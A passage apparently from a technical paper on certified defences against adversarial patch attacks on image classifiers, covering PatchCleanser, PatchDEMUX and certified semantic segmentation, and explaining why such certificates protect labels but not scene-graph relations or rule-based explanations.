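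Related work covers part of what is needed when the graph is generated from the attacked picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) certifies the labels of individual pixels. Its method masks parts of the picture, fills the gaps with another network and compares the results. On a dataset with 150 classes, it proved that 46% of pixel labels would stay the same under any patch covering 0.5% of the picture. Such a proof could show that an area remains labelled as tracks, but it would not cover the relation "on" between the train and the tracks.

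A developer could also use PatchCleanser to avoid bounding the graph, as CARE avoids bounding the rules. PatchCleanser works with any function from images to labels, so it could treat the scene graph generator, the rules and the classifier as one model. If this model returned "train" under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser would certify the label against any patch of the stated size, provided the object boxes were reliable. The certificate would not cover the explanation, because the door rule might produce "train" in one masked picture and the tracks rule in another.
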